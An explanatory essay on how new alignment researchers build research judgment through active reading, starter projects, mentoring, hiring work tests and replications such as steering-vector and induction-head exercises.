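# Starter projects, pairing and apprenticeship for new alignment researchers

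## What new alignment researchers need to learn

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, including very powerful ones, reliably do what people intend. *The Alignment Project*, a call for grant applications from the UK AI Security Institute, divides the work into preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt and designing systems that don't attempt them. Newcomers are students, software engineers, and experienced researchers from other fields, such as mathematics, physics or security studies. The call invites people who are only beginning to explore the subject, and in the first round the Institute and its funding partners awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

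### What reading can teach

Newcomers can learn much of what they lack by reading, including the field's concepts. For example, an hour with a tutorial is enough to understand what a linear probe is: a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true.

Research agendas and past results are also written down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out research priorities, from evaluating systems to assessing loss-of-control risk. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the teams at work and their papers. It includes a report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which got negative results with sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable parts, and decided to give the method lower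 priority. Reading this entry in the first week may save a newcomer months of work.

Papers are a poorer guide to how their authors decided what to do. Journals and conferences mostly publish ideas that worked, so readers see few failures, and papers rarely mention the experiments their authors considered and dropped. Readers can also easily believe, once they know a result, that they would have guessed it. Active reading partly fixes these problems. The reader stops after the motivation, writes down the experiment they would run, compares it with the real one, and then predicts the result before reading on. This lets them practise research decisions and check their answers within minutes, without taking up a supervisor's time. So the claim that people learn research better by doing it should be tested against active reading, which is a much better alternative than skimming abstracts.

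### Research judgment and slow feedback

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to make good open-ended research decisions, such as which question to take, which experiment to run next, which result to distrust and when to stop. This broad definition is more useful here than the common use of "taste" to mean only the choice of a question, because decisions with no obvious right answer come up throughout a project, including which oddity in the data deserves another day and which finding should lead the write-up. Recent attempts to measure judgment in AI systems define it about as broadly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own models in research, gives a similar list of which problems matter, which results to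 trust, and when an approach is a dead end.

Judgment depends partly on knowledge that researchers can get from reading. Someone who knows how a language model processes text will quickly rule out some experiments. The rest of judgment is closer to intuition, which people seem to build by making many decisions and finding out how each one went. Talent probably matters too, though experienced mentors tend to describe judgment as mostly learned.

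If that is right, the speed of learning depends on how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right. For a plotting choice or a bug fix, this takes minutes. It takes days to find out whether an experiment was well designed, and often weeks to find out whether it was the right one to run next or whether a line of work deserved more time. Feedback on the choice of a research question can take months. A researcher who makes a plot every ten minutes gets more than forty rounds of feedback in a working day, but gets only three rounds a year on research questions if each takes four months to judge. This is why newcomers usually become competent at running experiments long before they become good at choosing projects, and why common advice is to practise the skills with fast feedback first and borrow a question from someone else.

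The feedback loop is already slow, and alignment makes it slower. Much of the work concerns the risks of systems that do not exist yet, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) notes that no automatic score can settle many of the field's questions. A researcher may finish and publish a project and still not know whether the question was worth asking.

A mentor can shorten the wait for feedback on an idea. If testing an idea by experiment takes a month and an experienced researcher can comment on ten ideas in an hour, the mentor is about 7,000 times faster per idea. But the mentor may be wrong, and there is some evidence that experienced researchers often disagree about which questions to work on. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience and had four of them score each of 135 AI-written research proposals. When one researcher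 preferred one proposal to another, other researchers shared the preference 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Across all judgments, agreement after the discussions was 49%, slightly lower than before. Among judgments in which a researcher now reported strong confidence, agreement with people outside the conversation was 68%, though that figure rests on only 65 comparisons. Agreement was 77% on a final set of 92 pairs, which the team had limited to confident judgments with a clear gap in score.

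Some of the disagreement was trivial (one person had misread a proposal) and some was about whether a technique would work. More senior raters might have agreed with each other more. Still, a newcomer should probably treat a single verdict on a proposal as weak evidence and give more weight to a mentor's reasons and how sure the mentor is.

### Four decisions in one small project

Judgment is easier to study when it is broken into decisions that leave a record. Suppose a newcomer has trained a linear probe on true and false statements about geography, and the probe correctly classifies 95% of new statements of the same kind.

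A new researcher first has to choose a question. "Can probes detect lying?" is too broad to settle within a month. Whether more training data would raise a probe's accuracy from 95% to 96% is easy to answer, but the answer wouldn't change what anyone does. A better question is whether the same probe still works when the prompt tells the model to lie. Two weeks should be enough to find out, and either answer would matter to someone who hopes to use the probe as a lie detector. An observer can record the shortlisted questions and the reasons for the choice.

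The probe separates lies from honest answers 80% of the time, and the newcomer now has to pick the next experiment. The result has at least two explanations. The probe may respond to falsehood, or it may respond to the word "lie", which so far has appeared only in the prompts that produced lies. Trying a larger model is tempting but wouldn't distinguish between them. A better experiment tells the model to lie about rivers and be honest about mountains, and swaps the topics in half of the prompts, so that the word "lie" comes before every answer, including the honest ones. Accuracy should hold up if the probe responds to falsehood, but drop towards 50% if it responds to the word. The newcomer's predictions under each explanation, made before the run, show how they chose the experiment.

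When a newcomer's probe reaches 62% accuracy, the result could be a small real effect or luck. A newcomer who doubts it retrains the probe five times on different random portions of the data and gets anything from 51% to 66%, so a single 62% is very weak evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 experienced researchers direct experiments on AI development problems. In the transcripts they reviewed, the researchers with the strongest runs began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later threw out any one-off improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, one of the AI models that attempted the same problems, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

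Newcomers also need to learn when to stop. Suppose the average over the repeats is 57%, and another week on other parts of the model does no better. The newcomer can keep searching, or can write up the finding that the original 80% came mostly from the wording of the prompt, and move on. Stopping is hard after three weeks of work, and newcomers tend to become convinced of their ideas well before they can tell the good ones from the bad. It helps to write down at the start what result would end the project, and an observer can then check whether the newcomer kept to it. Small steps help too. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the human experts typically changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs together and rarely abandoned an idea partway.

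A newcomer learns from some of the four decisions much sooner than from others. Repeating a probe five times takes an afternoon, but the newcomer may not know whether the question was a good one until other researchers have used or ignored the answer.

### Scoring the decisions

The existing tests of these decisions are for AI models, but their designs would also work on people. In *TasteVal*, the person or model under test only proposes experiments and draws conclusions. The same separate AI agent writes the code in every run, which keeps programming skill out of the score. *TasteVal* measures experimental judgment by the computing time needed to reach a given result, so someone who needs 20 hours on one chip, where the best expert needed 40, is rated as having twice the expert's judgment.

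The test gives people a fixed problem, so they don't have to choose a question. It also provides a fast and reliable measure of progress, which alignment projects often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that measure on four of their eight tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell to 49% and 40% of its former level. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks, but the results are a reason to be careful about assuming that scores on tidy problems apply to untidy ones.

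Anthropic staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed AI models only what had happened up to that moment, and asked them for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI's step or the researcher's was better. Because the researcher's choice had room for improvement in every case, the test cannot show whether models or people have better judgment overall. It can rank models on the same moments, and could rank newcomers trained by different methods in the same way.

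The closest thing to a score for choosing a research question is agreement with experienced researchers, as in *TASTE*. Those researchers also disagree with each other, which limits what such a score can show.

### Four ways of learning by doing

Four methods are in common use for passing judgment on:

- A starter project is a small, bounded piece of real work that a team gives a newcomer mainly so that they learn from it.
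- In a replication, the newcomer rebuilds a published result to see whether it comes out the same.
- Pairing puts two people on one task at the same time, with their reasoning spoken aloud.
- An apprenticeship is months of real research under a more experienced person who gives regular feedback.

Starter projects, replication, pairing and apprenticeship each change how newcomers get feedback. A starter project is short, so the newcomer can finish it and learn within days or weeks, rather than months, how the whole project turned out. In a replication, the newcomer doesn't have to choose a question and has a known answer to check against. In pairing, the newcomer hears an experienced partner's reasons while the partner is making a decision, and an apprenticeship adds a mentor's opinion on decisions whose results take a long time to appear. Pairing with a senior colleague and apprenticeship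 also take up the time of experienced researchers, who are scarce, so it matters whether these methods teach more than a reading list does.

### What would show that a method beats reading

A convincing study of apprenticeship needs a comparison group that spends the same number of hours reading actively about the same topic and making predictions along the way. Most people get better at research over three months in which they think about little else, so improvement among apprentices alone doesn't show that apprenticeship caused it.

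The study also needs to measure how well newcomers make research decisions. Satisfaction is the usual substitute. MATS (2026), a fellowship that places newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, reports an average rating of 9.4 out of 10 from the fellows in its latest program. But people can enjoy three months of research without getting better at choosing experiments. Self-rated confidence is a worse measure, because newcomers tend to feel sure of their views early. Papers from supervised projects reflect the mentor's decisions as well as the newcomer's, and often the mentor chose the question. A clean test would give newcomers a new problem to work on without their mentor.

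Finally, the study has to rule out a selection effect, a difference in outcomes caused by who was admitted rather than what they were taught. MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. But its applicants already wanted to enter the field, and they were screened through some mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. We can't tell from the alumni record how many of those admitted would have found a job in the field anyway. If 75% would have, the program would account for 5 percentage points of the 80, but if only 30% would have, it would account for 50.

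The surest way to separate the effect of supervision from that of ability is to choose among qualified applicants by lottery. If no one will run a lottery, researchers can compare people who barely got in with people who barely missed, or look for an event, such as a mentor's sudden departure, that changed who received supervision for reasons unrelated to ability.

A twelve-week study may be long enough to show whether newcomers design better experiments or check their results more often. A change in how they choose questions could take a year or more to show. Detecting that change would also require many newcomers, because the experts who would score their choices often disagree.

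## A small first project

Most public advice on running a starter project in alignment comes from training programs. There seems to be little public detail on the first tasks that safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research give new hires. Software companies have studied first tasks more closely, and Microsoft has let researchers interview and shadow its new developers.

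### Nanda's mini-projects

The most detailed scheme is probably Neel Nanda's. Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside AI models, and has mentored about 50 junior researchers. In his scheme, newcomers spend at most a month on the basics, such as coding a small language model from scratch. They then spend two to four weeks on mini-projects of one to five days each. After each one, they spend at least an hour on a post-mortem, reviewing what they tried, what worked and what they would do differently. They then work in sprints of one to two weeks, each ending with another post-mortem and a decision to continue or switch to a new project. The default is to switch unless the project is going very well.

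The scheme's main advantage is that newcomers finish more projects. Four weeks of three-day projects gives them six, and another four weeks of sprints adds two to four. In two months they can see how eight to ten whole projects turn out, compared with one if they spent that time on a single project.

Nanda's mini-projects require almost no skill at choosing a research question or writing up results. Newcomers take their question from someone else, for instance by extending a published paper, and they don't have to write the project up for the public.

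This advice comes from one experienced mentor, and nobody has compared it with other ways of spending the same weeks. It also comes from a field where experiments are unusually quick and cheap. In AI governance or learning theory, few questions can be answered in three days, so a first project there may need to last two weeks or more.

### Choosing the task

A first project should produce something that somebody would use, or at least read, but that nobody is waiting for. Open-source software projects apply much the same rule when they set bugs aside for volunteers. The fixes will ship, but nobody's schedule depends on them.

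An urgent first task can go well, but the newcomer then depends on help from the team when it has the least time. For *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021), Ju, Sajnani and colleagues interviewed 32 Microsoft developers who had recently joined a new team and 15 managers who had recently received someone new. Twelve of the developers had started with whatever came next on the team's priority list, and eight of those found their tasks challenging. One had no confidence in handling an urgent task and wondered why the manager had assigned it. Another enjoyed the pressure, because the whole team was too busy to mind mistakes or questions.

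The task also has to be feasible, which is hard for a newcomer to judge. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, has a guide to first projects that take 20 to 40 hours and are finished within a week. Its suggestions include fixing two to five small issues in a tool that safety researchers use, repairing a published paper's code so that others can run it, and reproducing a published finding with one small change. People with only 20 hours should pick a paper whose code is available, since writing it from scratch can take far longer. One reader objected that finding a suitable paper could use up much of the week. That seems right, and it's a good reason for the mentor to supply the shortlist. Preparing one takes work, though. Open-source maintainers have found that checking whether a bug suits a newcomer can take nearly as much work as fixing it.

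Finally, results should arrive quickly. If each experiment needs an overnight training run, a newcomer sees at most five results in a week. With ten-minute experiments, they can see five in a morning and get several wrong without losing much time.

A mentor can offer three feasible questions and ask the newcomer to pick one and explain why. This gives the newcomer a little practice in choosing questions without risking the week on one that turns out to be infeasible.

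### An example with happy and sad prompts

One of Nanda's practice exercises is about the right size. The newcomer has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then runs them all through GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model small enough for a laptop. At each layer, GPT-2 Small represents every word or word fragment as a list of 768 numbers, its activations. The newcomer takes the activations at a middle layer, averages them over the happy prompts and over the sad prompts, and subtracts one average from the other:

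*v* = mean(happy) − mean(sad)

The result, *v*, is a steering vector. While the model writes new text, the newcomer adds a multiple of it to the activations *h* at the same layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *α* sets the strength of the push. A second language model rates how happy the new text sounds, and the ratings should go up.

So far this is a tutorial. The instructions specify nearly every step, and the newcomer knows what result to expect. The main choice left is *α*, which takes some trial and error because a weak push does nothing and a very strong one produces gibberish. An AI agent could write all the code, so a newcomer who only wants the ratings to rise may learn very little.

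The exercise becomes a starter project when it has an open question. For example, does *v* raise the ratings because it is related to happiness, or would any vector of the same size raise them too? Researchers developed RMU, a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, thinking it relied on a meaningful steering vector, but later work found that a random vector worked just as well.

Before running anything, the newcomer writes half a page giving the question, the first experiment (compare *v* with ten random vectors of the same length), a prediction, and a stopping point. This project ends after three days, or sooner if the random vectors raise the ratings as much as *v* does.

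Suppose that ordinary text from the model averages 4.5 out of 10 for happiness, that *v* raises it to 7, and that the random vectors leave it between 4 and 5. That answers the question, since *v* has an effect that the random vectors don't. But when the newcomer finally reads the generated text on the third day, half of it is about birthdays and sunshine, which also fill the happy prompts. Perhaps *v* represents cheerful topics and has little to do with mood. To find out, the newcomer could write new pairs of prompts, with both prompts in a pair describing the same event, such as a football match that one narrator's team won and the other's lost, and then rebuild the vector.

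That would take two more days, and the newcomer has to decide whether to continue. They have reached the written stopping point, and the new question is good enough to be the next mini-project, but carrying on would also be defensible. Either way, in three days the newcomer has designed a control, found a reason to distrust a good result, and made a decision about stopping that they can discuss with a mentor.

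### Check-ins and the review

A five-day project takes only 80 minutes of a mentor's time: ten minutes to read the plan, ten minutes on each of the next four days, and half an hour at the end. The daily check-ins are mainly for finding out whether the newcomer is stuck on something unrelated to research.

New people are often stuck in this way without saying so. For *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again* (2008), Begel and Simon spent two months shadowing developers who were in their first six months at Microsoft. Their companion paper, *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, draws on 85 hours of watching eight recent graduates at work. The graduates could program and write design specifications. According to *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), Third Bit's notes on a talk by Begel, their problems came mainly from poor communication rather than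 a lack of technical skill. They also spent much more time reading code than writing it, and more time reproducing and reporting bugs than fixing them.

In a later O'Reilly book chapter, Begel and Simon describe a new developer, Vadim, who was having trouble reproducing a bug. A colleague who was not his official mentor read the bug report with him and worked out that it was ambiguous. A newcomer may well assume that the fault is their own in cases where an experienced person would suspect the instructions fairly early. Begel and Simon conclude that new developers do best with intensive mentoring in the first month, from someone who shows them how the work is done as well as where to find things.

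Eight people at one company is a small sample, and the studies were observational, so they can't show that more mentoring would have made the graduates better developers. But a newcomer to research has at least as many ways to get stuck, since the instructions are vaguer and nobody knows the right answer. Nanda's rules of thumb are useful here. During a mini-project, a newcomer who has learned nothing for two hours should change approach, and after two or three dead ends it's fine to change problem. Before any experiment longer than 30 minutes, they should ask whether they could learn as much from something quicker.

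The review at the end works best with the original half page at hand. The newcomer goes through the decisions in order and asks, for each one, whether they could have known better at the time. In the steering example, reading twenty of the generated texts on the first day would have revealed the birthdays two days earlier. The lesson of reading the outputs before averaging the scores applies to nearly every later project. If an experiment failed for a reason nobody could have foreseen, there may be nothing to change.

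### How much help a newcomer needs

Education researchers have spent decades on a version of this question, and the results favour learning by doing only under certain conditions.

*Active Learning Increases Student Performance in Science, Engineering, and Mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies of university courses to compare traditional lectures with classes in which students solved problems, discussed or answered questions. Active learning raised scores on exams and similar tests by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 68th percentile. About 34% of students failed under lecturing and 22% under active learning.

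The effects are large and well supported, but the comparison was with sitting in a lecture. A newcomer who reads actively is already doing much of what the students in the better courses did. The study is therefore good evidence against passive reading but little evidence about whether a project beats active reading. The exams also had right answers, which most research decisions don't have.

How much guidance a learner gets matters a great deal. *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) combined 164 studies in which learners had to work something out for themselves. Those who had no assistance did 0.38 standard deviations worse than people who received explicit teaching. Learners who had help, such as feedback, worked examples or prompts to explain their reasoning, did 0.30 standard deviations better than people taught in other ways. Giving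 a newcomer a topic and coming back in a month resembles learning without assistance.

Novices tend to learn more from studying worked examples, in which someone has written out each step of a solution, than from tackling the same problems unaided. *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) attributes this to how few new things people can hold in mind at once. Searching for a solution uses up that capacity, leaving novices little for noticing which general approach would have worked. The advantage of worked examples shrinks as learners gain knowledge, because they can guide themselves.

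The paper drew several replies. Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007) objected that it had lumped problem-based and inquiry learning together with unguided discovery, when good versions of both contain a lot of scaffolding, meaning help that lets learners do what they can't yet do alone and that teachers withdraw as the learners improve. Kuhn (2007) argued that the right teaching method depends on what students are supposed to learn, and that the skills of inquiry are themselves worth teaching. Kuhn's objection matters most for research. A worked example is probably the best way to learn what a steering vector is, but a newcomer learning to choose experiments will at some point have to choose some. Still, the two sides disagree less about someone's first week than their titles suggest, since neither would leave a beginner alone with an open problem.

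Managers at Microsoft seem to have reached a similar view from experience. Ju and colleagues found three ways of assigning first tasks: start simple and add complexity, follow the priority list, or give the newcomer a loosely defined problem to explore. In a follow-up survey, 86% of managers said they started junior developers on simple tasks, compared with 49% for senior developers. About 6% gave juniors a loosely defined problem, and 28% gave one to seniors. One interviewee whose first task was exploratory had still not delivered it when the researchers called, and felt pressure because colleagues were delivering more often. Rodeghero (2022), whose team surveyed 267 engineers who joined Microsoft during the pandemic, also recommends a simple first task.

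This gives only limited support. Only 37 of the 754 managers Ju and colleagues contacted replied, and their answers describe what managers do, which may not be what works. The study relied on people's own accounts of their learning, confidence and social ties, and didn't test their skill. Ju and colleagues call for experiments that compare the three strategies.

Together, the studies suggest giving a newcomer a lot of help with some parts of a first project and very little with others. Mentors should share facts and tools freely. For example, it's best to leave out the first token of each prompt when building a steering vector, because its activations are abnormal. A newcomer could lose a day finding this out, when a mentor could have told them in ten seconds. The mentor should also provide the research question and at least one worked example, ideally a finished project of the same size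 with its dead ends left in. Recordings of researchers at work serve the same purpose, and Nanda has published several.

The newcomer should choose the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop before hearing what the mentor would have done. If the mentor answers first, the newcomer never finds out whether their own choice was good. The mentor can give less help over the next few projects, perhaps offering a broad area instead of a question by the third project and only comments by the first sprint. This pace is a guess, since none of these studies followed researchers.

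### How first projects go wrong

Some projects are too simple to require any decisions. Installing the team's software, correcting its documentation and rerunning a finished script with a new model name are useful on the first day and get people used to the tools. One Microsoft manager planned one week of such work, then two or three weeks of small bugs and simple features, then several months in one area. Ju and colleagues note that simple tasks soon stop being suitable. A quick check is whether two sensible people could do the task differently and argue about it afterwards. If they couldn't, the task won't teach a newcomer judgment.

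Choosing a project that nobody needs is a less obvious mistake, because Nanda's mini-projects are throwaway by design. When nobody needs the result, nobody reads it carefully, and the newcomer loses the feedback that is hardest to get elsewhere, on whether the question was worth asking and whether the conclusion was clear. Defenders of such projects point out that students in older sciences spend years on toy problems that no serious researcher would work on, and become good researchers partly as a result, which is a fair argument for practising techniques on unimportant problems. Finding one person who wants to know the answer partly solves the feedback problem. Someone who repairs a broken research tool, for instance, gets feedback from the people who maintain it.

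This is also why BlueDot and Nanda differ about writing up. BlueDot tells people to spend at least one full day on the write-up, or 40% of a 20-hour project if a day is eight hours. Its readers are mostly looking for a way into the field, and a public write-up can bring them collaborators or a job. Nanda's newcomers do several mini-projects in a row. If each project takes three days, adding a day of polishing to each would mean finishing three projects in the time they could have done four. For someone who already has a mentor, one page for the mentor to read is probably enough until the first sprint.

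The last common failure is the project that never ends. It usually starts with a reasonable extension, such as one more model or control, and after a month the newcomer has had only one round of feedback on choosing a project and deciding when to stop. This is also bad for morale. In Ju and colleagues' interviews, slow progress lowered new developers' confidence even when they knew that nobody expected them to finish soon, and 88% of the developers surveyed agreed that delivering tasks frequently builds confidence. Besides the written stopping point, it helps to set a review date and keep it even if the results aren't ready. But people can overcorrect, and Nanda also warns against switching ideas so often that one never learns how to get unstuck.

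### The same format as a hiring test

A small research task shows how someone makes decisions, so it can also help mentors decide whom to take on. To join Nanda's training stream at MATS in 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their own choosing, and sent in a write-up. Nanda looked for interesting problems, sound decisions, scepticism and clear writing, and allowed any AI tools. According to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a mailing-list announcement, about 32 people would then enter a five-week online exploration phase before a smaller group went on to the full program. In the previous round, participants spent three weeks preparing part-time, which included mini-projects, and then two weeks in a full-time sprint in pairs. Nanda chose about eight of them, largely on the strength of their sprints.

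MATS as a whole uses shorter tests. Applicants for empirical research in its winter 2027 program take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill. They have three to five hours for the coding part, and mentors can add their own work tests.

Evidence on how well such tests work is mixed. In hiring generally, Criteria Corp, which sells employment tests, reports that the estimated correlation between work-sample tests and job performance fell from 0.54 in a 1998 review of the research to 0.33 in a 2021 one. The estimate for structured interviews was 0.42. A correlation of 0.33 means the test accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance.

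An unsigned analysis of selection data from five rounds of MATS (2026) found that a standard coding test was good at predicting who got in. A randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among those admitted, scores barely correlated with mentors' later ratings of their work. This may be partly because those admitted had similar scores, which makes any correlation hard to see. Still, the result suggests that coding tests miss much of what mentors come to value.

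Tests of research decisions might do better, but it's hard to tell so far. For MATS's summer 2026 program, 393 applicants took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors wanted to work with 47% of the applicants in the top band and 12% of those in the bottom band. The scores were nearly unrelated to MATS's ratings of the same people's applications, so the test was measuring something the ratings didn't. But mentors seem to have known the test results when they chose, and their choices don't show how the applicants later performed.

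MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* comes closest to a result on longer projects. Mentors wanted to work with 13 of 23 people Nanda had trained (57%), compared with 19% of all applicants at the final stage of the empirical track. Eight of the 13 had failed the program's own screening. If other mentors made those choices, watching someone do research for several weeks seems to reveal ability that an application form misses. But Nanda may have made some of the choices himself, and the training may have improved people's ability as well as revealed it.

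People who know that a project meant to teach them will also decide whether they are selected have good reason to pick a safe question, hide their confusion and present a weak result as a strong one, all habits that a first project is supposed to correct. Nanda acknowledges that some participants find the competition in the exploration phase very stressful. A team that has already hired someone can avoid the problem by not grading the first project and telling them so.

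## Replicating a known result

A newcomer who makes a mistake in an open project may never find out. Suppose a bug in the steering-vector project adds the vector at the wrong layer. The happiness ratings still rise, but by less than they should. Nobody knows how much they should rise, so the newcomer writes up the smaller number, and a mentor who reads the write-up would probably miss the mistake too.

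Replicating a known result gives newcomers something to check their work against. If a paper reports a rise from 4.5 to 7 and the newcomer gets 5, something differs between the two pieces of work, and the newcomer has to find out what. This feedback arrives as soon as the run finishes and takes none of a mentor's time.

The published answer can also be wrong, or right only under conditions the paper doesn't mention, so how much a newcomer learns from a mismatch depends a lot on which paper they pick.

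### The steps

The best papers to learn from have a simple setup and a large effect. It also helps if the experiments use a model that anyone can download. The same model given the same input produces almost exactly the same numbers every time, so a mismatch nearly always has a cause that the newcomer can find. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, is much harder to replicate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018) warns that randomness in the tasks and training methods makes reported results hard to interpret.

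Before running anything, the newcomer writes down the result they expect and how far off the actual result would have to be to count as a failure. This is useful even when the answer is in the paper, because people often disagree about whether a result has replicated. Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), in *Eleven years of student replication projects*, compared two sets of ratings of how well 176 student replications in psychology had succeeded. The ratings differed for 26% of the projects.

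The newcomer then rebuilds the experiment from the paper's description, without the authors' code. Running that code would reproduce the result but wouldn't require the newcomer to make any of the decisions behind it. But papers can't always describe every important setting and engineering trick, as Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex noted in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), where they rebuilt a well-known reinforcement learning system. A reasonable compromise is for the newcomer to check the authors' code only after getting a result and coming up with at least one explanation for any mismatch.

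When the results differ from the paper's, the newcomer may have made a mistake, the paper may have omitted a detail, or one of the two runs may have been lucky. Repeating the run with a different random seed is a simple way to test for luck. To find a mistake or a missing detail, the newcomer can feed the same input to both versions and look for the first step where the values differ.

Once the results match, the newcomer changes one thing and predicts what will happen. The paper may not contain the answer this time, so the prediction is a better test of whether they understood the result.

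### A worked example: induction heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Jordan" followed "Michael" earlier in an article and "Michael" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Jordan" and raises its probability as the next token. This requires another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the token after it. The induction head uses that information to find the token that followed "Michael" last time.

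In the standard test, the newcomer picks 50 tokens at random, repeats them in the same order, and feeds all 100 to GPT-2 Small. Grammar and general knowledge don't help with random tokens, so the model can predict the second half well only by copying from the first.

The measure is the loss at each position:

loss = −ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the loss is measured in nats. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats per token.

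The newcomer can now predict the results. On the first copy, the average loss should be at least 10.8, because the tokens are drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary and no model can do better on average than giving them all equal probability. GPT-2 Small will probably do worse, perhaps 12, since it gives more probability to tokens that would make sense in ordinary text. The first token of the second copy should be just as hard to predict, because there is no sign yet that a repeat is starting. After that the loss should fall sharply. Giving equal probability to the 50 tokens already seen would result in a loss of ln 50, or 3.9 nats, while giving the right token a probability of 80% would result in a loss of only 0.2. An average below 1 would therefore mean that the model is using the order of the tokens as well as which ones appeared.

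TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, which accompanies a library Neel Nanda wrote for this kind of research, runs the test and plots a steep drop at the halfway point. Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 2B* (2024) gives figures for a similar test on a Google model, using 20 random digits repeated once. Accuracy was around 5–10% on the first copy, roughly chance for ten digits, and rose to about 80–100% after four digits of the second. The model may have needed four because each digit appears about twice in a string of 20, so a single digit isn't enough to identify the position in the string. Fifty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 almost never include a duplicate, so GPT-2 Small should need fewer than four. The newcomer can check this prediction too.

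Next, the newcomer looks for the heads responsible. During the second copy, the earlier appearance of the current token is 50 places back, and the token that followed it is 49 places back. For each of the model's 144 heads, the newcomer calculates the average share of attention that goes to that following token. A perfect induction head would score 100%, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 1.4%. In the TransformerLens notebook, head 5 in layer 5 has an extremely high score.

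One easy mistake here is to compare the model's output with the wrong token. The output at position 60 is a prediction about token 61, and a newcomer who checks it against token 60 will see a high loss all the way through. In open research, they might conclude that GPT-2 Small can't copy patterns, but in a replication they already know it can, so they look for the bug.

The second bug is measuring attention 50 places back instead of 49. The loss curve looks perfect, and some heads may still stand out, because models also have heads that attend to earlier appearances of the same token. In that case the newcomer has misidentified a real type of head, and will notice only if they compare their heads with those in the published analysis.

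With illustrative figures for the loss, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Loss, first copy | Loss, second copy | Heads that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | 12 | 0.5 | Induction heads, including head 5 in layer 5 |
| Output compared with the current token | 12 | 12 or more | Induction heads, including head 5 in layer 5 |
| Attention measured 50 places back | 12 | 0.5 | Heads that find the same token |

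Some mismatches aren't the newcomer's fault. For example, they may get a loss of 10 on the first copy, which should be impossibly low. If they used the notebook's settings, this is because the notebook draws from only 9,000 of the tokens, which lowers the minimum loss to ln 9,000, or 9.1. In a different exercise, the notebook's text describes switching off head 7 in layer 0, but the code switches off head 8. A newcomer who follows the text is unlikely to get the printed loss of 5.453, and may waste an hour looking for a bug in their own code.

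A good next change is the number of layers. Olsson and colleagues explain that one-layer models have no induction heads, because the two heads involved must be in different layers. TransformerLens includes tiny one-layer and two-layer models, so the newcomer can predict that the loss will drop sharply only in the two-layer model. It may still fall somewhat in the one-layer model if that model has learned to favour tokens it has already seen. These models also need a special marker at the start of the input and will probably break without it. A newcomer who tested only the one-layer model and forgot the marker could get the predicted result for the wrong reason. Running the two-layer model in the same way guards against this.

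The whole exercise can be done in a few days. In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, one learner reports spending about eight hours on it, mostly on course material.

### Eight months on one paper

Larger replications can take far longer than planned. Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes rebuilding a method from OpenAI and DeepMind for training an agent on human feedback instead of a programmed reward. Rahtz's estimate of three months was meant to be pessimistic, but the side project took about eight and cost about $850 in computing.

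Most of the work was debugging. Getting the system to work on even a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version. One bug took a couple of months to find. Rahtz had forgotten to scale the images fed into one part of the system, but that part's accuracy still looked fine. Rahtz got a clue from asking why the system worked much better when given the difference between successive video frames instead of the frames themselves, an improvement that seemed too good. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the background, which suggested a problem with the scaling.

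The published answer was a less reliable guide here than it is for induction heads. Late in the project, Rahtz reran a setup that had worked before, and it succeeded only one time in three. At that rate, three runs in a row would all fail about 30% of the time even without a bug. Rahtz also found a mistake in code that was already training successfully, and fixing it broke the training. So newcomers who stop looking for mistakes once their numbers match the paper's will miss some.

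Rahtz developed better habits during the replication. A training run could take ten hours, so trying the first idea that came to mind could waste a lot of time. Rahtz learned to list the possible explanations first, pick the run that would best distinguish between them, and keep a detailed log. Before each run, Rahtz also imagined that it had failed and asked what the likely cause was.

Even so, Rahtz concluded that the project had improved engineering ability a lot but had done very little for research ability, which had been the goal. Reading influential papers and writing critical analyses of them might have been a better use of the time. This is one person's opinion of their own progress, but it counts against replication as a way to learn research.

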